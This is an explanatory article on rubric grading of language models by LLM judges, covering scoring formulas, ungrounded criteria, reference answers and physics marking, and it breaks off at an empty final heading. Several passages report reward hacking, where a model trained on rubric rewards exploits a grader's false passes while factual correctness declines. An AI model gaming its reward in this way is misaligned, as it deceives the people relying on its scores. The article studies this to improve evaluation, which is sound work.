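# Rubric criteria that are as hard to check as the original task

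## What a rubric asks of its judge

A rubric is a list of statements, called criteria, used to score a piece of work. Teachers mark essays and exams with rubrics, and AI researchers now use them to score large language models on tasks that have no single correct output, such as writing medical advice, legal explanations or research reports. A judge reads the answer and decides whether it meets each criterion, and a formula turns these verdicts into a score. The judge can be a person, but is usually another language model when there are many answers to score. Without a rubric, the judge gives a single verdict on the whole answer, called a holistic judgement.

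Rubric grading rests on the assumption that several narrow questions are easier to answer than one broad question. This is often true, but some criteria are short and narrowly worded, yet only a judge who could have done the task can check them.

In an invented example, a tenant asks a language model whether her landlord may keep £400 of her deposit because the carpet is worn. In 150 words, the model explains the difference between ordinary wear and damage, then tells her that the landlord may keep the money, which is wrong under the law where she lives. The rubric for grading this reply has four lines.

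| Criterion | Weight | True of this answer? |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is under 200 words | 1 | Yes |
| The answer distinguishes ordinary wear from damage | 3 | Yes |
| The legal conclusion is correct | 5 | No |
| The answer advises the tenant to stop paying rent | −2 | No |

The weight sets how much a criterion counts, and a negative weight marks something the answer should avoid. Three of these criteria are easy to check, because the judge only has to count words, notice a distinction, and notice a piece of advice. To check the criterion about the legal conclusion, the judge has to work out the answer to the tenant's whole question. A judge that knows no tenancy law is no more able to check that criterion than to answer her, and it may agree with the answer it is grading because the wording is confident.

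### From verdicts to a score

The usual score is the sum of the weights of the statements that hold, divided by the sum of the positive weights and limited to the range 0 to 1. The tenant's answer gets (1 + 3) / (1 + 3 + 5), or 0.44. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) build an open-source grading framework around this formula in *Autorubric*.

Other formulas turn the same verdicts into different scores. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define a score that also gives credit for each fault the answer avoids, which would raise this answer's score to 6/11, or 0.55. Either way, the answer gets about half the marks despite telling the tenant the wrong thing. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this effect, in which easy criteria can make up for a missed critical one under a weighted sum, compensation.

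Under an all-or-nothing rule, meeting some criteria can't make up for failing others, so the tenant's answer scores zero. This standard is harsh. On the benchmark in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), the best model met every criterion on only 40.4% of the tasks, and five models did so on less than 5%. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, take a middle course. They sort criteria into hard rules, which count 0 or 1, and principles, which the judge grades from 0 to 100. They scale the average of the principles to stay below 1, so high scores on principles can't outweigh a broken hard rule. But meeting one hard rule can still make up for breaking another, and if the word limit and the legal conclusion are both hard rules, they count equally.

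The judge can also combine the criteria into one score. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare the weighted sum with "implicit aggregation", in which the judge sees all the criteria at once and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. Implicit aggregation gave their best results, and they found fixed weighted sums brittle. When the judge gives graded scores instead of yes or no, a criterion's actual influence may not match its assigned weight. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge can separate good responses from bad ones correctly on every criterion but leave a much wider gap between them on one criterion than on another, so that equal weights produce unequal gains.

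A scoring formula can't correct a wrong verdict. If the judge marks the wrong legal conclusion in the tenant's answer as correct, the result is a false pass, which is a verdict of "met" on a criterion that the answer does not meet. The answer then scores a perfect 1 under the weighted sum and also passes the all-or-nothing rule.

### Where rubrics are in use

Benchmarks are the most visible use of rubrics. OpenAI's HealthBench, built with 262 physicians, uses 48,562 criteria to score models on 5,000 health conversations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Doctors wrote the criteria, but a model applies them. UK Government BEIS's *HealthBench* page documents an implementation with a setting for the judge model's instructions. ResearcherBench, which tests systems that search the literature and write reports, has 931 criteria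 for 65 questions, weighted from 1 for a nice extra to 3 for a core finding.

The stakes are highest when rubrics are used in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer receives a number called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely. For mathematics and code, a program can often supply the reward by comparing a final answer or running tests. Rubrics extend the method to tasks where no such program exists. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model on medical and scientific questions with rubrics of 7 to 20 items each. It scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than a model trained on a judge's plain ratings. (The same judge model, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the rewards and graded the results, so part of the gain may be a better fit to that judge.) Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided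 Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trace the method from text to software agents, images and audio. Frontier developers also use it. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that for hard-to-verify tasks it replaced conventional reward models with rubric-guided data and a judge that reasons in words.

A false pass does more harm in training than in a benchmark, because the model learns to produce more of whatever earned it. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) gives an example with research plans. Scores from the weaker grader used in training kept rising, but for some of the grading guidelines, scores from a stronger grader stopped rising with them.

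Developers also use rubrics to filter training data and monitor agents. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) give an example of monitoring. A coding assistant has hidden instructions never to reveal secret keys and never to mention that rule. When a user asks for a key, the assistant refuses and cites the rule. The judge is supposed to check whether the assistant avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. Instead, it checks whether the key stayed secret, and marks the criterion as met.

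### Why split a judgement at all

The general case for splitting starts from the fact that checking is often easier than doing. The AI researcher Jason Wei discusses this in a 2025 essay, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. A team of engineers needs years to build a site like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly see whether it works. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, adds an example that internet security depends on. Nobody can practically recover two 1,000-digit primes from their product, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second.

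Few tasks have a rubric as close to ideal as Sudoku's. Every row, column and box must contain the digits 1 to 9, and the grid must keep the printed clues. A child who cannot solve the puzzle can check all of these conditions, and together they determine whether the solution is correct.

Wei says that the asymmetry has exceptions. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and following someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing one's own. Some things are harder to check than to produce. An essay may take longer to fact-check than to write, and proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes one sentence, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. Wei also notes that preparation can create an asymmetry. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and with good test cases nobody has to read the code. Some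 work can remain even after preparation. A list of famous Dutch footballers helps to check answers to "Name a Dutch soccer player", but someone still has to look up any name that isn't on the list.

Wei measures how hard something is to check mostly by the time and effort it takes. Applying a rubric also depends on the judge's competence, and more time may not make up for a lack of it. A tenancy lawyer can see in ten seconds that the landlord is in the wrong, but a judge who doesn't know the law couldn't work that out from the same 150 words in ten hours.

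Another, narrower reason to score criteria separately is that a judge weighing several qualities at once tends to let a good impression of one raise its marks for the others (the halo effect). Rao and Callison-Burch therefore send each criterion to the judge in a separate call. Separate verdicts also let a researcher see which criteria the judge gets wrong, which a single overall score hides.

### Where the difficulty can go

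The argument that frames the cases in this reference is its own. Take a rubric whose criteria together settle whether an answer is good: once the verdicts are in, only arithmetic remains. A judge able to check every criterion could then judge the whole answer, by going down the list and doing the sum. So if the whole is beyond the judge, at least one of these must hold:

- some criterion is beyond the judge too;
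- the rubric omits something, and its criteria do not settle the matter after all;
- the rubric brings in knowledge that the judge lacked.

The tenant's rubric illustrates each of them. As written, it has one criterion that a judge can't check without knowing the law. If that criterion is removed, the remaining checks are easy, but an answer that costs the tenant £400 gets full marks. If it is replaced with "The answer tells the tenant that a landlord may not charge for ordinary wear", any judge who can read can check it, but the person writing the rubric has to know the law instead.

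Real rubrics often make the judge's work easier by stating the finding that a response must contain. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) trains a model on expert-written criteria, one of which requires the response to identify that a computer's power supply is too weak for its graphics card. The judge can check this without knowing anything about power supplies. If the criterion had required only a correct compatibility check, the judge would have had to work out whether the parts were compatible.

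Gunjal and colleagues require that a judge be able to assess each rubric item without outside context or specialist knowledge. On an expert task, a rubric can meet that requirement only if it includes the specialist knowledge or omits the parts that need it. They included it by having stronger models write the rubrics from reference answers, which were already accepted as correct. In one comparison on HealthBench, a model trained on plain ratings scored 23.9%, one trained with rubrics written without reference answers scored 32.0%, and one trained with rubrics written from reference answers scored 35.9%. The gain from 32.0% to 35.9% isolates the value of the reference answers. The larger gain from 23.9% to 32.0% is harder to interpret, because even a rubric written without a reference answer adds knowledge of what matters in the particular case. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse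 than rubrics written for each question.

Omissions from a rubric are harder to notice, since the judge can be right about every criterion listed. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with a strong judge that agreed with a panel of three frontier models on about 92% of criteria. Judges who had the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model improved on completeness and on criteria that reward including a particular item, while its factual correctness, conciseness and relevance declined. Better checking of the listed criteria could not have caught these declines.

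"Able to check" has to mean able to check reliably; otherwise the argument is too strong. ResearcherBench averages about 14 criteria per question. If a judge is right 95% of the time on each criterion and its errors are independent, it gets all 14 right slightly less than half the time. When the score is a weighted sum, some of those errors cancel and the total may still be close to the correct score. But if an answer must meet every criterion to pass, a single error is enough to fail an answer that should have passed.

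The argument has one exception. Some judges are able to check every part of a task but fail to do so when asked for one overall verdict, because they lose track in a long document or attend to one requirement and forget another. Splitting the task makes it easier for these judges by having them check each part in turn. In Wei's 900-digit sum, for example, the total work stays the same, but each column takes only primary-school arithmetic.

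Peng and colleagues have evidence that such judges exist. They had six models check criteria either one per call or several at once. On research reports, which average about 7,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), bundling made little consistent difference. On the records of coding agents, which average about 49,000 tokens, every model lost accuracy once a call held four or five criteria, often by more than ten points. The models and criteria were the same in both conditions, so the loss cannot come from missing knowledge. In another test, they asked the same judge repeatedly and took the majority verdict. This also improved accuracy, again more on the coding records, but nearly all of the benefit came within three to five votes. Repetition averages out occasional lapses but doesn't correct errors that a judge makes every time.

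### What makes a single check hard

Some criteria are hard to check because they require expertise. To apply "The legal conclusion is correct", the judge has to know the law, and reading the answer more carefully won't help if it doesn't. Ungrounded criteria are hard in this way because they require a factual check but give the judge nothing to check against.

A judge may also have to search for what is missing. Suppose the tenant's rubric also required that "the answer mentions every deadline the tenant has to meet". The judge can look up each deadline in the answer and find them all accurate, but the answer can still fail the criterion by leaving one out. To find the omission, the judge has to draw up its own list of deadlines, which is a good part of what the tenant asked for. Every criterion that requires completeness has this problem.

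A judge may also have to find evidence in a long record. Anyone would recognise a violation of "The agent never deleted a file without asking", but it may be one line among hundreds of commands, failed attempts and repairs. To confirm that there was no violation, the judge has to read them all.

Splitting a criterion helps most with locating evidence, because the judge can look for one thing on each pass through the record. It helps with noticing missing items only if the rubric's writer lists each one, and with a lack of expertise only if the writer supplies the answer. Many criteria combine these difficulties. To check that a review has found every security flaw in a large program, for example, the judge must locate evidence, notice what is missing and understand security. Wei's diet example is a different case, because the evidence does not exist yet and so no judge can check the claim.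 Peng and colleagues dropped related criteria from their benchmark, such as one that demanded the "most up-to-date" information without fixing a date.

For everything else, how hard a criterion is to check depends on the judge. On the criteria for research reports in that benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached a balanced accuracy of 94.7% (the average of its accuracy on met and on unmet criteria, where guessing gives 50%). Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, reached 51.6% on the same criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar spread on medical criteria, where agreement with their panel ranged from 61.9% for the weakest judge to 92.6% for the strongest. In the errors they traced during training, the judges typically accepted half of a two-part requirement, credited a claim that the answer only implied, or accepted an answer that only addressed the right general topic, so ignorance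 of medicine may not be the main cause. Strong judges also differ in which criteria they get wrong. Peng and colleagues compared the mistakes of three leading models and found an average overlap of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding records. The overlap would be much larger if difficulty depended only on the criteria.

A judge's tools also affect what it can check. Language models are unreliable at counting words by reading, so they can misjudge even the simplest criterion in the tenant's rubric, the word limit. Liu and Wang give their judge a Python interpreter for mechanical criteria, which a program can check from the text. This makes the word limit trivial to check but doesn't help with the legal conclusion.

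*DeepSeek-V4* ties the judge to the task most closely, because the model being trained also serves as the judge. DeepSeek trains the model to do the task and to judge answers together, and credits this with making the scoring robust. But if checking a criterion takes the same skill as doing the task, and the rubric doesn't supply the answer, the criterion will be hard to check on exactly the questions the model can't yet answer.

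## "The totals are correct": criteria that leave out the answer

Suppose a task is to compute the totals of 30 invoices, and the rubric has one line, worth ten points: "Totals are correct." Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, use this example to illustrate "ungrounded verification", one of nine faults in their taxonomy of the ways a rubric can fail. (All ten authors list Snorkel AI, a company that sells data for training and evaluating models, so they have a commercial interest in the quality of rubrics.)

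The criterion is clear, but a judge can check the model's 30 totals only by adding up the invoices itself, which means redoing the whole task. If the judge adds up each invoice correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all 30 right only about 55% of the time. It would therefore find a mistake in a perfect answer about 45% of the time.

With the 30 totals printed in the rubric, the same judge only has to compare two lists. The rubric should also specify whether the totals include tax, how to round them, and whether 29 correct totals out of 30 earn any points.

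### What counts as ungrounded

Aich and colleagues call a criterion ungrounded when it requires a check that the rubric's writer could have grounded or limited but didn't. Grounding means supplying an answer key, a list of acceptable variants, a tolerance or a rule for deciding. Limiting means saying what to check, how much of it to check, and what to do when sources conflict. Any one of three omissions is enough to make a criterion ungrounded.

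| What the rubric leaves out | Examples | What the judge has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| The expected output of a task that has a knowable answer | "Totals are correct"; an extraction, a translation or a database query with no key | The answer |
| Limits on an open-ended factual check | "All facts are true", "links work", "restaurants are open right now" | A choice of what to check, which sources to trust and how many errors to allow |
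| A standard of measurement | "Exactly 20 pages" | A font, a page size and margins |

Of these omissions, only a missing answer makes a criterion as hard as the task. Skill doesn't help with "exactly 20 pages", because two equally able judges can choose different margins and reach different verdicts. Checking "All facts are true" can take more work than the task itself, as in Wei's example of the essay that takes longer to fact-check than to write. When the answer is missing, the criterion is only as hard as the task. "Totals are correct" is a mild case, because a judge with a spreadsheet can total 30 invoices quickly. "The legal conclusion is correct" has the same fault but is harder to check, because a judge can't work out the answer with a spreadsheet.

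The taxonomy separates ungrounded criteria from subjective ones. "The summary is clear and sufficiently detailed" is subjective, because no fact would settle it. Aich and colleagues illustrate a well-grounded criterion with a task to extract every email address from a text. The rubric lists the correct addresses, specifies which unusual forms count, and deducts a point for each missing address.

They classify ungrounded verification as a reliability problem, meaning that different graders, or the same grader on different days, may reach different verdicts. That understates the problem, because a judge that misreads the tax line on every invoice in the same way will give reproducible verdicts that are all wrong.

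### Finding the fault in a rubric

To test whether faults like this have detectable effects, Aich and colleagues deliberately damaged 60 expert-written rubrics. Half came from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work products, and half from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical tasks that models carry out through a command line. To create ungrounded criteria, a language model rewrote half of the criteria in each rubric, deleting expected values, named sources, tolerances and procedures but keeping the demand that the answer be correct. The researchers also damaged each rubric in seven other ways, such as deleting criteria or merging them in pairs, which gave 480 damaged versions. For 15 of the tasks, they also made versions with lighter and heavier damage, which added 240 for a total of 720.

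They then measured every rubric with 17 numerical signals, several of them borrowed from educational and personnel testing. One of these, the content validity ratio, is based on a panel of N experts who vote on whether a criterion is essential to the task. If n of them vote yes, the ratio is (n − N/2) / (N/2), which runs from −1 to 1. The panel here was five expert personas played by GPT-5.5, so four yes votes give 0.6. Other signals include the number of criteria, their estimated relevance to the task, and how much they repeat each other.

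A linear probe, a simple classifier that takes weighted sums of the signals, correctly classified the kind of damage in 75.0% of the 480 rubrics, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.8 read the task and the rubric and picked a fault from a list. It scored 56.7% and identified none of the 60 rubrics with ungrounded criteria.

The comparison favours the probe because its input is the change in each signal between a damaged rubric and the clean original, while Claude saw only one version of each rubric. Someone who has just written a rubric has no clean original, and Aich and colleagues acknowledge that diagnosis outside their experiment would need norms drawn from many rubrics instead. Claude's score also covers the 60 undamaged rubrics, for which the right answer was "none", and it recognised only 18% of those. On the damaged rubrics alone, its accuracy works out at about 61%. Some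 of the undamaged rubrics may also have had faults. By the researchers' own measure, 10 of the 48 whose weights they could assess gave more weight to less essential criteria.

But none of this explains away the zero. Removing the answers also had little effect on the signals. None shifted by more than 0.32 standard deviations, while rewriting criteria so that a padded answer could satisfy them shifted one signal by 2.83. The probe caught 78% of the ungrounded cases, but it relied on a faint pattern in which relevance dropped slightly and the content validity ratio did not collapse, and it often confused these cases with subjective ones.

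This is probably because the signals mostly measure whether a criterion matters. Experts will agree that correct totals are essential whether or not the rubric includes them. A criterion without its answer still reads well, so people notice the omission only when they try to apply it.

### Writing the answer into the criterion

The usual fix is to put the answer into the criterion. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) have language models write rubrics. Their instructions to the models give "Mentions the capital city of Canada" as an example of a bad criterion and "Mentions the capital city of Canada is Ottawa" as a good one. Similarly, a criterion that accepts any 2023 Nobel laureate in physics is bad unless it lists them: Pierre Agostini, Ferenc Krausz and Anne L'Huillier. In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026)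 give similar guidance to the experts who wrote their benchmark of 820 reasoning problems. A criterion should read "Calculates the length of side AB as 12 meters", not just "Calculates the length of side AB".

The change matters even more when the judge must ignore its own knowledge. Shen and colleagues, for example, instruct the judge not to consider anything outside the rubric. Under the bad version of the Canada criterion, a judge that follows this instruction would have to pass an answer that gives the capital as Toronto, because the answer does mention a capital city.

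They also instruct rubric writers not to answer the question directly in a criterion. When the answer is a single fact, this rule contradicts the first one, because a rubric for "What is the capital of Canada?" can't contain everything the judge needs and also withhold the answer. In one of their published examples, the model that wrote the rubric sensibly broke the second rule. The question is how many apples are left if there are 10 today and one was eaten yesterday, and the first criterion is that the response "States that there are 10 apples remaining today".

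Their examples also include a ten-option law question about whether a student's reputation for dishonesty is admissible in a suit for malicious prosecution. An early criterion required that the response "Correctly considers the legal elements required to prove malicious prosecution". The refined rubric lists those elements: someone started criminal proceedings, the proceedings ended in the accused's favour, there was no probable cause, and there was malice. A judge with no legal training can check for those four things. But none of the ten final criteria identifies the correct option, so a response could discuss the law well, earn most of the points and still choose the wrong option.

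As with the tenant's rubric, the writer now has to know the answer. Patel and colleagues report that when experts wrote the criteria, each problem took about 11 person-hours, including deriving the reference answer, writing the criteria and reviewing them, or roughly 9,000 hours for the whole benchmark. This can still be worthwhile, because the writer solves the problem once and the judge can then apply the criteria to thousands of answers. The writer can also be better qualified than the judge. But someone has to solve each new problem before writing criteria for it.

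When a language model writes the rubric, it may not know the answer either. If it writes down a wrong one, a judge told to ignore its own knowledge will apply the mistake to every response. That is arguably worse than omitting the answer, since a competent judge could have correctly checked a criterion that left the answer out. Rubrics from a weak writer can also make judging less accurate than having no rubric. Shen and colleagues found this with GPT-4o on JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs, when it used rubrics it had written from the question alone, though they attributed the drop to generic, noisy criteria.

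Gunjal and colleagues gained about four points on HealthBench by writing their rubrics with reference answers. This is the best available estimate of how much a known answer helps. A reference answer can help by prompting the writer to state specific answers and by making those answers more likely to be right, but the comparison can't separate these two effects.

### How well judges apply finished criteria

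A judge can still misapply a criterion that professionals have written with care. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) at the company Handshake AI tested this in *Rubricon*, their work on generating rubrics. Their judge sees a response and a single criterion but not the task, so the criterion has to include any other information needed to apply it. They compared four models' verdicts with those of experts on more than 3,400 pairs of responses and criteria from ProfBench, a benchmark of professional tasks.

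The paper measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, so that 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. With the paper's own instructions to the judge, GPT-5 mini reached 0.581, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.580, GPT-5.2 0.560 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.556. GPT-5 mini, a small, cheap model, did as well as the larger ones. This is the pattern to expect if the criteria contain the knowledge the judge needs, because a more capable judge would then have little advantage. But noise in the experts' verdicts could also hold every judge to about the same level.

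A kappa of 0.58 is only moderate agreement, and taking a majority vote over repeated runs wouldn't raise it much. GPT-5 mini's verdicts over eight runs matched each other on 97.2% of criteria, so most of its disagreements with the experts are the same from run to run.

People without the relevant expertise did worse. On a subset of 367 criteria, their verdicts matched the experts' 64.0% of the time, for a kappa of 0.281. GPT-5 mini reached 72.5% and 0.455 on the same subset. So being able to read the criteria was not enough to apply them, even though experts had written them. ProfBench's subtitle describes its rubrics as requiring professional knowledge "to answer and judge". Tkachenko and colleagues don't report separate figures for criteria that state an answer and criteria that don't, so their check of how well judges apply professional criteria can't show how much the repair helps. They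 left ProfBench's chemistry tasks out of their main comparisons because they found vague criteria and inconsistent demands for numerical precision there.

### When the judge disagrees with the reference

The repair assumes that the judge will accept the answer it is given. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this using short factual questions with false reference answers. For a question whose reference answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, they swapped in either a plausible alternative, Jens Lehmann, or a random person, Joyce John II, who never played football. They also wrote two candidate answers, one matching the original reference and one matching the swapped one. The judge was told to mark a candidate correct if it agreed with the reference provided, so it could grade by comparing names, without knowing anything about football.

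Many judges were much less accurate when given swapped references. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% with randomly swapped ones, and from 99.1% to 77.1% with plausible swaps. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 36.2% with random swaps.

A judge that ignored the reference and marked every answer by its own (correct) knowledge would score 0% in the swapped condition, because it would reject the candidate that matches the reference and accept the one that doesn't. A judge that rejected everything would score 50%. GPT-4o scored close to that, and Lee and colleagues found that scores dropped most sharply when a judge should have accepted a candidate that matched the swapped reference. To score below 50%, as Llama did, a judge has to accept some answers that contradict the reference.

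The judges seem to fail because the reference conflicts with the answers they would give themselves, not because they can't follow the instructions. When Lee and colleagues chose a false reference that the judge had already given as its own answer, accuracy barely changed. When they swapped in famous people, about whom models have learned a lot, the judges did worse than with obscure ones. Asking the judge to reason first, showing it examples and giving it more detailed instructions did not solve the problem.

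They conclude that greater capability doesn't remove the weakness, and some larger Qwen models did do worse than smaller ones. But in their tests GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any dataset, with either kind of swap. A reasoning version of Qwen3 30B lost 13.8 points on SciQ with random swaps, while the ordinary version lost 49.3. The problem therefore looks most serious for cheap judges that answer without reasoning, which are attractive in training because a judge may have to grade millions of responses.

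A judge is sometimes right to overrule the reference. If the writer has made a mistake, a judge that knows better is the last safeguard, and one that defers will pass the mistake on. A deliberately false reference can even be used to test the judge's competence, since a judge that can't do the task has no way to notice the error. Rubric writers can tell a judge to defer to the reference or to catch errors in it, but the more it defers, the fewer errors it can catch.

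### Correct answers that the reference omits

References can also be right but incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) studied how often this happens with factual questions. In a pilot, human annotators judged 115 of 141 answers correct. Exact matching against the reference list rejected 48 of those 115, or 42%, and accepted none of the wrong answers. Some rejected answers were paraphrases, others were missing from an incomplete list, and others conflicted with a partly wrong reference. Accepting any answer that contained a reference cut the rejections to 19 but let through 2 of the 26 wrong answers.

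A language model can recognise a paraphrase of a listed answer, but it needs facts from its training or a lookup to recognise a correct answer that isn't listed. In EVOUNA, a larger collection of answers with labels based on references, Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the answers marked incorrect are factually correct. Only about 4% of those marked correct are wrong. For 26 correct answers that had been marked incorrect, judges given only the references gave average scores of about 0.3 out of 1, and judges also given retrieved facts gave averages between 0.65 and 0.78.

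Judges are prone to passing wrong answers when a criterion doesn't include the correct one. Adding a reference answer makes these false passes rare, but it leads judges to fail correct answers that the criterion's writer didn't think of. In one set of 624 answers, judging by reference was too lenient on 5 and too strict on 66.

False fails can also lead a system to withhold correct answers. Feng and colleagues studied systems that state a confidence in each answer and withhold the answer when that confidence is too low. Developers choose a rule for adjusting the confidence by comparing it with correctness labels. When the labels mark many correct answers as wrong, this comparison favours rules that lower the confidence. In the pilot, with a confidence threshold of 0.8, the rules chosen this way withheld 57 more correct answers per 100 than the model's raw confidence did, and only 8 more wrong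 ones. On fresh questions the difference was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

Their remedy, a grader called FactForm, accepts an answer that matches the reference unless it also contains a false statement about the thing asked. If the answer doesn't match, the grader consults a short note of evidence from Wikipedia. The program searches for this evidence using only the question, so that the answer can't influence the search. If the note is inconclusive, the judge uses its own knowledge, and a "correct" verdict then earns less than full marks. This is a good example of a bounded procedure because it specifies what to look up, where to look, and what to do when nothing turns up.

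Feng and colleagues compared FactForm, on fresh EVOUNA answers, with a judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts from the references alone. On average, FactForm took much less credit away from correct answers (0.082 points against 0.198) but gave more credit to wrong ones (0.073 against 0.027). That tradeoff may be reasonable in a benchmark, but the stricter judge could be safer in training, where false passes do more harm.

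The problem grows as tasks become more open-ended. Tkachenko and colleagues had a model compare a response with an expert's answer, list the flaws, and turn them into new criteria. They dropped this step because the criteria tended to turn the expert's particular choices into requirements, which risked penalising valid alternatives. They also found that the human-written answers supplied with HealthBench don't score highly under its rubrics, so even an expert's answer can be a poor reference for grading.

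A criterion that accepts only one of several good answers has a different fault, which Aich and colleagues call rigidity in their taxonomy. A writer trying to ground a criterion can easily introduce it. The Nobel example avoids this because the prize had exactly three winners and the criterion names them all. A writer can do the same for 30 invoice totals or the length of a side. For a treatment plan or a piece of legal advice, the writer would have to foresee every good answer, or state the few facts that all good answers share and leave the rest to the judge.

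## "The solution is correct": physics answers and mathematical proofs

The criterion "The solution is correct" restates the task. To apply it to a physics answer, a judge needs to know the physics, whether it solves the problem itself and compares results or reads the working closely enough to catch any mistake.

*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) measures how well five language models mark physics answers and how much it helps to show them the solution. The central experiment uses 1,151 questions from British school exams and university textbooks, most of them worth one or two marks. The answers came from GPT-3.5, a much older model, which earned full marks on 57% of the questions. Three people at Durham University marked every answer using the official solution, and the study treats the majority mark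 as correct.

Each model marked the same answers without seeing a solution, with the correct solution, and with a false one. DeepSeek-V3.2 made the false solutions by altering the correct ones mechanically, for example by flipping a sign, doubling the main number or changing it by a factor of ten. The table shows the average gap between a model's mark and the human mark, as a fraction of the marks available.

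| Judge | No solution | Correct solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 |
| Average of the five marks | 0.127 | 0.083 | 0.316 |

For comparison, a judge that gave every answer zero would have an error of about 0.62. The human markers' error was 0.051, though this figure is slightly too low because each marker helped decide the majority mark.

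Giving the models the correct solution cuts the error of the averaged marks by about a third, and letting a model reason can help as much. In the main experiment, the models had to return a mark without writing out their working. When DeepSeek-V3.2 reasoned step by step first, its error without the solution fell from 0.185 to 0.108, about the same as its error with the correct solution and no reasoning. This is what one would expect if marking without a solution amounts to solving the problem.

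On 13 questions, all five models, grading without a reference solution, gave full marks to an answer that human markers had given zero. One of these questions was to find the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool 28 metres long, 8.5 metres wide and 1.8 metres deep. GPT-3.5 calculated only the weight of the water, about 4.2 million newtons. The official answer is 28 million newtons, because the air above the pool also presses down. Nothing about the wrong answer looks odd, so to catch the mistake a judge has to work out what "total" includes, which is the only hard part of the question.

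When the models were given the official solution, they made this kind of unanimous mistake on only 2 questions. But the number of fully correct answers that they all gave zero rose slightly, from 9 to 12. The models already tended to reject answers over small differences, such as 9.361 yards where the textbook has 9.4, and the official solution gave them more to be strict about.

Results differed for the other formats in the study. Durham doesn't release solutions to its university exams, so the models marked 771 of those questions without any. Their errors were larger, between 0.20 and 0.25, but they still ranked the answers in roughly the same order as the examiners, with rank correlations between 0.61 and 0.69 (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation). On 1,400 scientific plots, the correlations reached 0.84 to 0.91 without a reference, probably because a marker can see whether the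 axes, units and labels are sensible.

Human markers' rankings of 275 short essays had an average correlation of just 0.054 with one another, and no model's ranking correlated measurably better with their combined marks. Showing the models some marked essays cut their average error from 13.4 marks out of 100 to 3.2, but their rankings were still no better than chance. The models had learned where marks usually fall, but had not become better at telling a good essay from a bad one. The swimming pool problem is different because it has a right answer, which the judges missed.

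When a question has a right answer, disagreement between judges also helps locate their errors. If a person re-marks the fifth of the school and textbook answers on which the five models disagree most, they cover 59% of the total error. For the essays, choosing what to re-mark this way does worse than choosing at random.

### Judging questions one can't answer

If grading without a solution requires solving the problem, a judge should do well on questions it can answer and badly on the rest. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering et al., 2025) tested this with 1,200 model responses that people had labelled correct or incorrect. The questions came partly from existing datasets and partly from BFF-Bench, a harder set written for the purpose. A model's ability to grade responses to a question was strongly linked to its ability to answer that question. Even judges that agreed well with the human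 labels overall struggled on questions they couldn't answer.

Average accuracy can easily hide this. Suppose a judge can answer 80% of the questions in a benchmark, and it grades responses with 95% accuracy on those questions and 55% on the rest. Its overall accuracy is 87%, which looks respectable, but it is close to guessing on the hardest fifth of the questions.

The connection doesn't prove that judges grade badly because they don't know the answer, since a badly worded question could cause a judge to make mistakes in both answering and grading. But the remedy Krumdick and colleagues recommend, a correct reference answer written by a person, fits the first explanation.

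JudgeBench, a benchmark from 2024, tests the same ability with pairs. Each pair contains one correct and one incorrect response by the same model to a hard question, so style offers little clue to which is correct. When the benchmark came out, GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing. Later raw scores tend to overstate how good judges are. *Reliability without Validity*, an audit of 21 judges on JudgeBench and two other benchmarks, found that correcting for chance lowered agreement by 33 to 41 percentage points. It also found that some judges' verdicts were very stable when they were asked again but depended heavily on the order of the two responses.

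Developers can use a small number of expert labels to correct a mediocre judge's biases statistically. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* shows that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it is grading, no correction method can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. The newest models may well be better than any available judge, so for them the reduction would be modest.

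### When the solution is wrong

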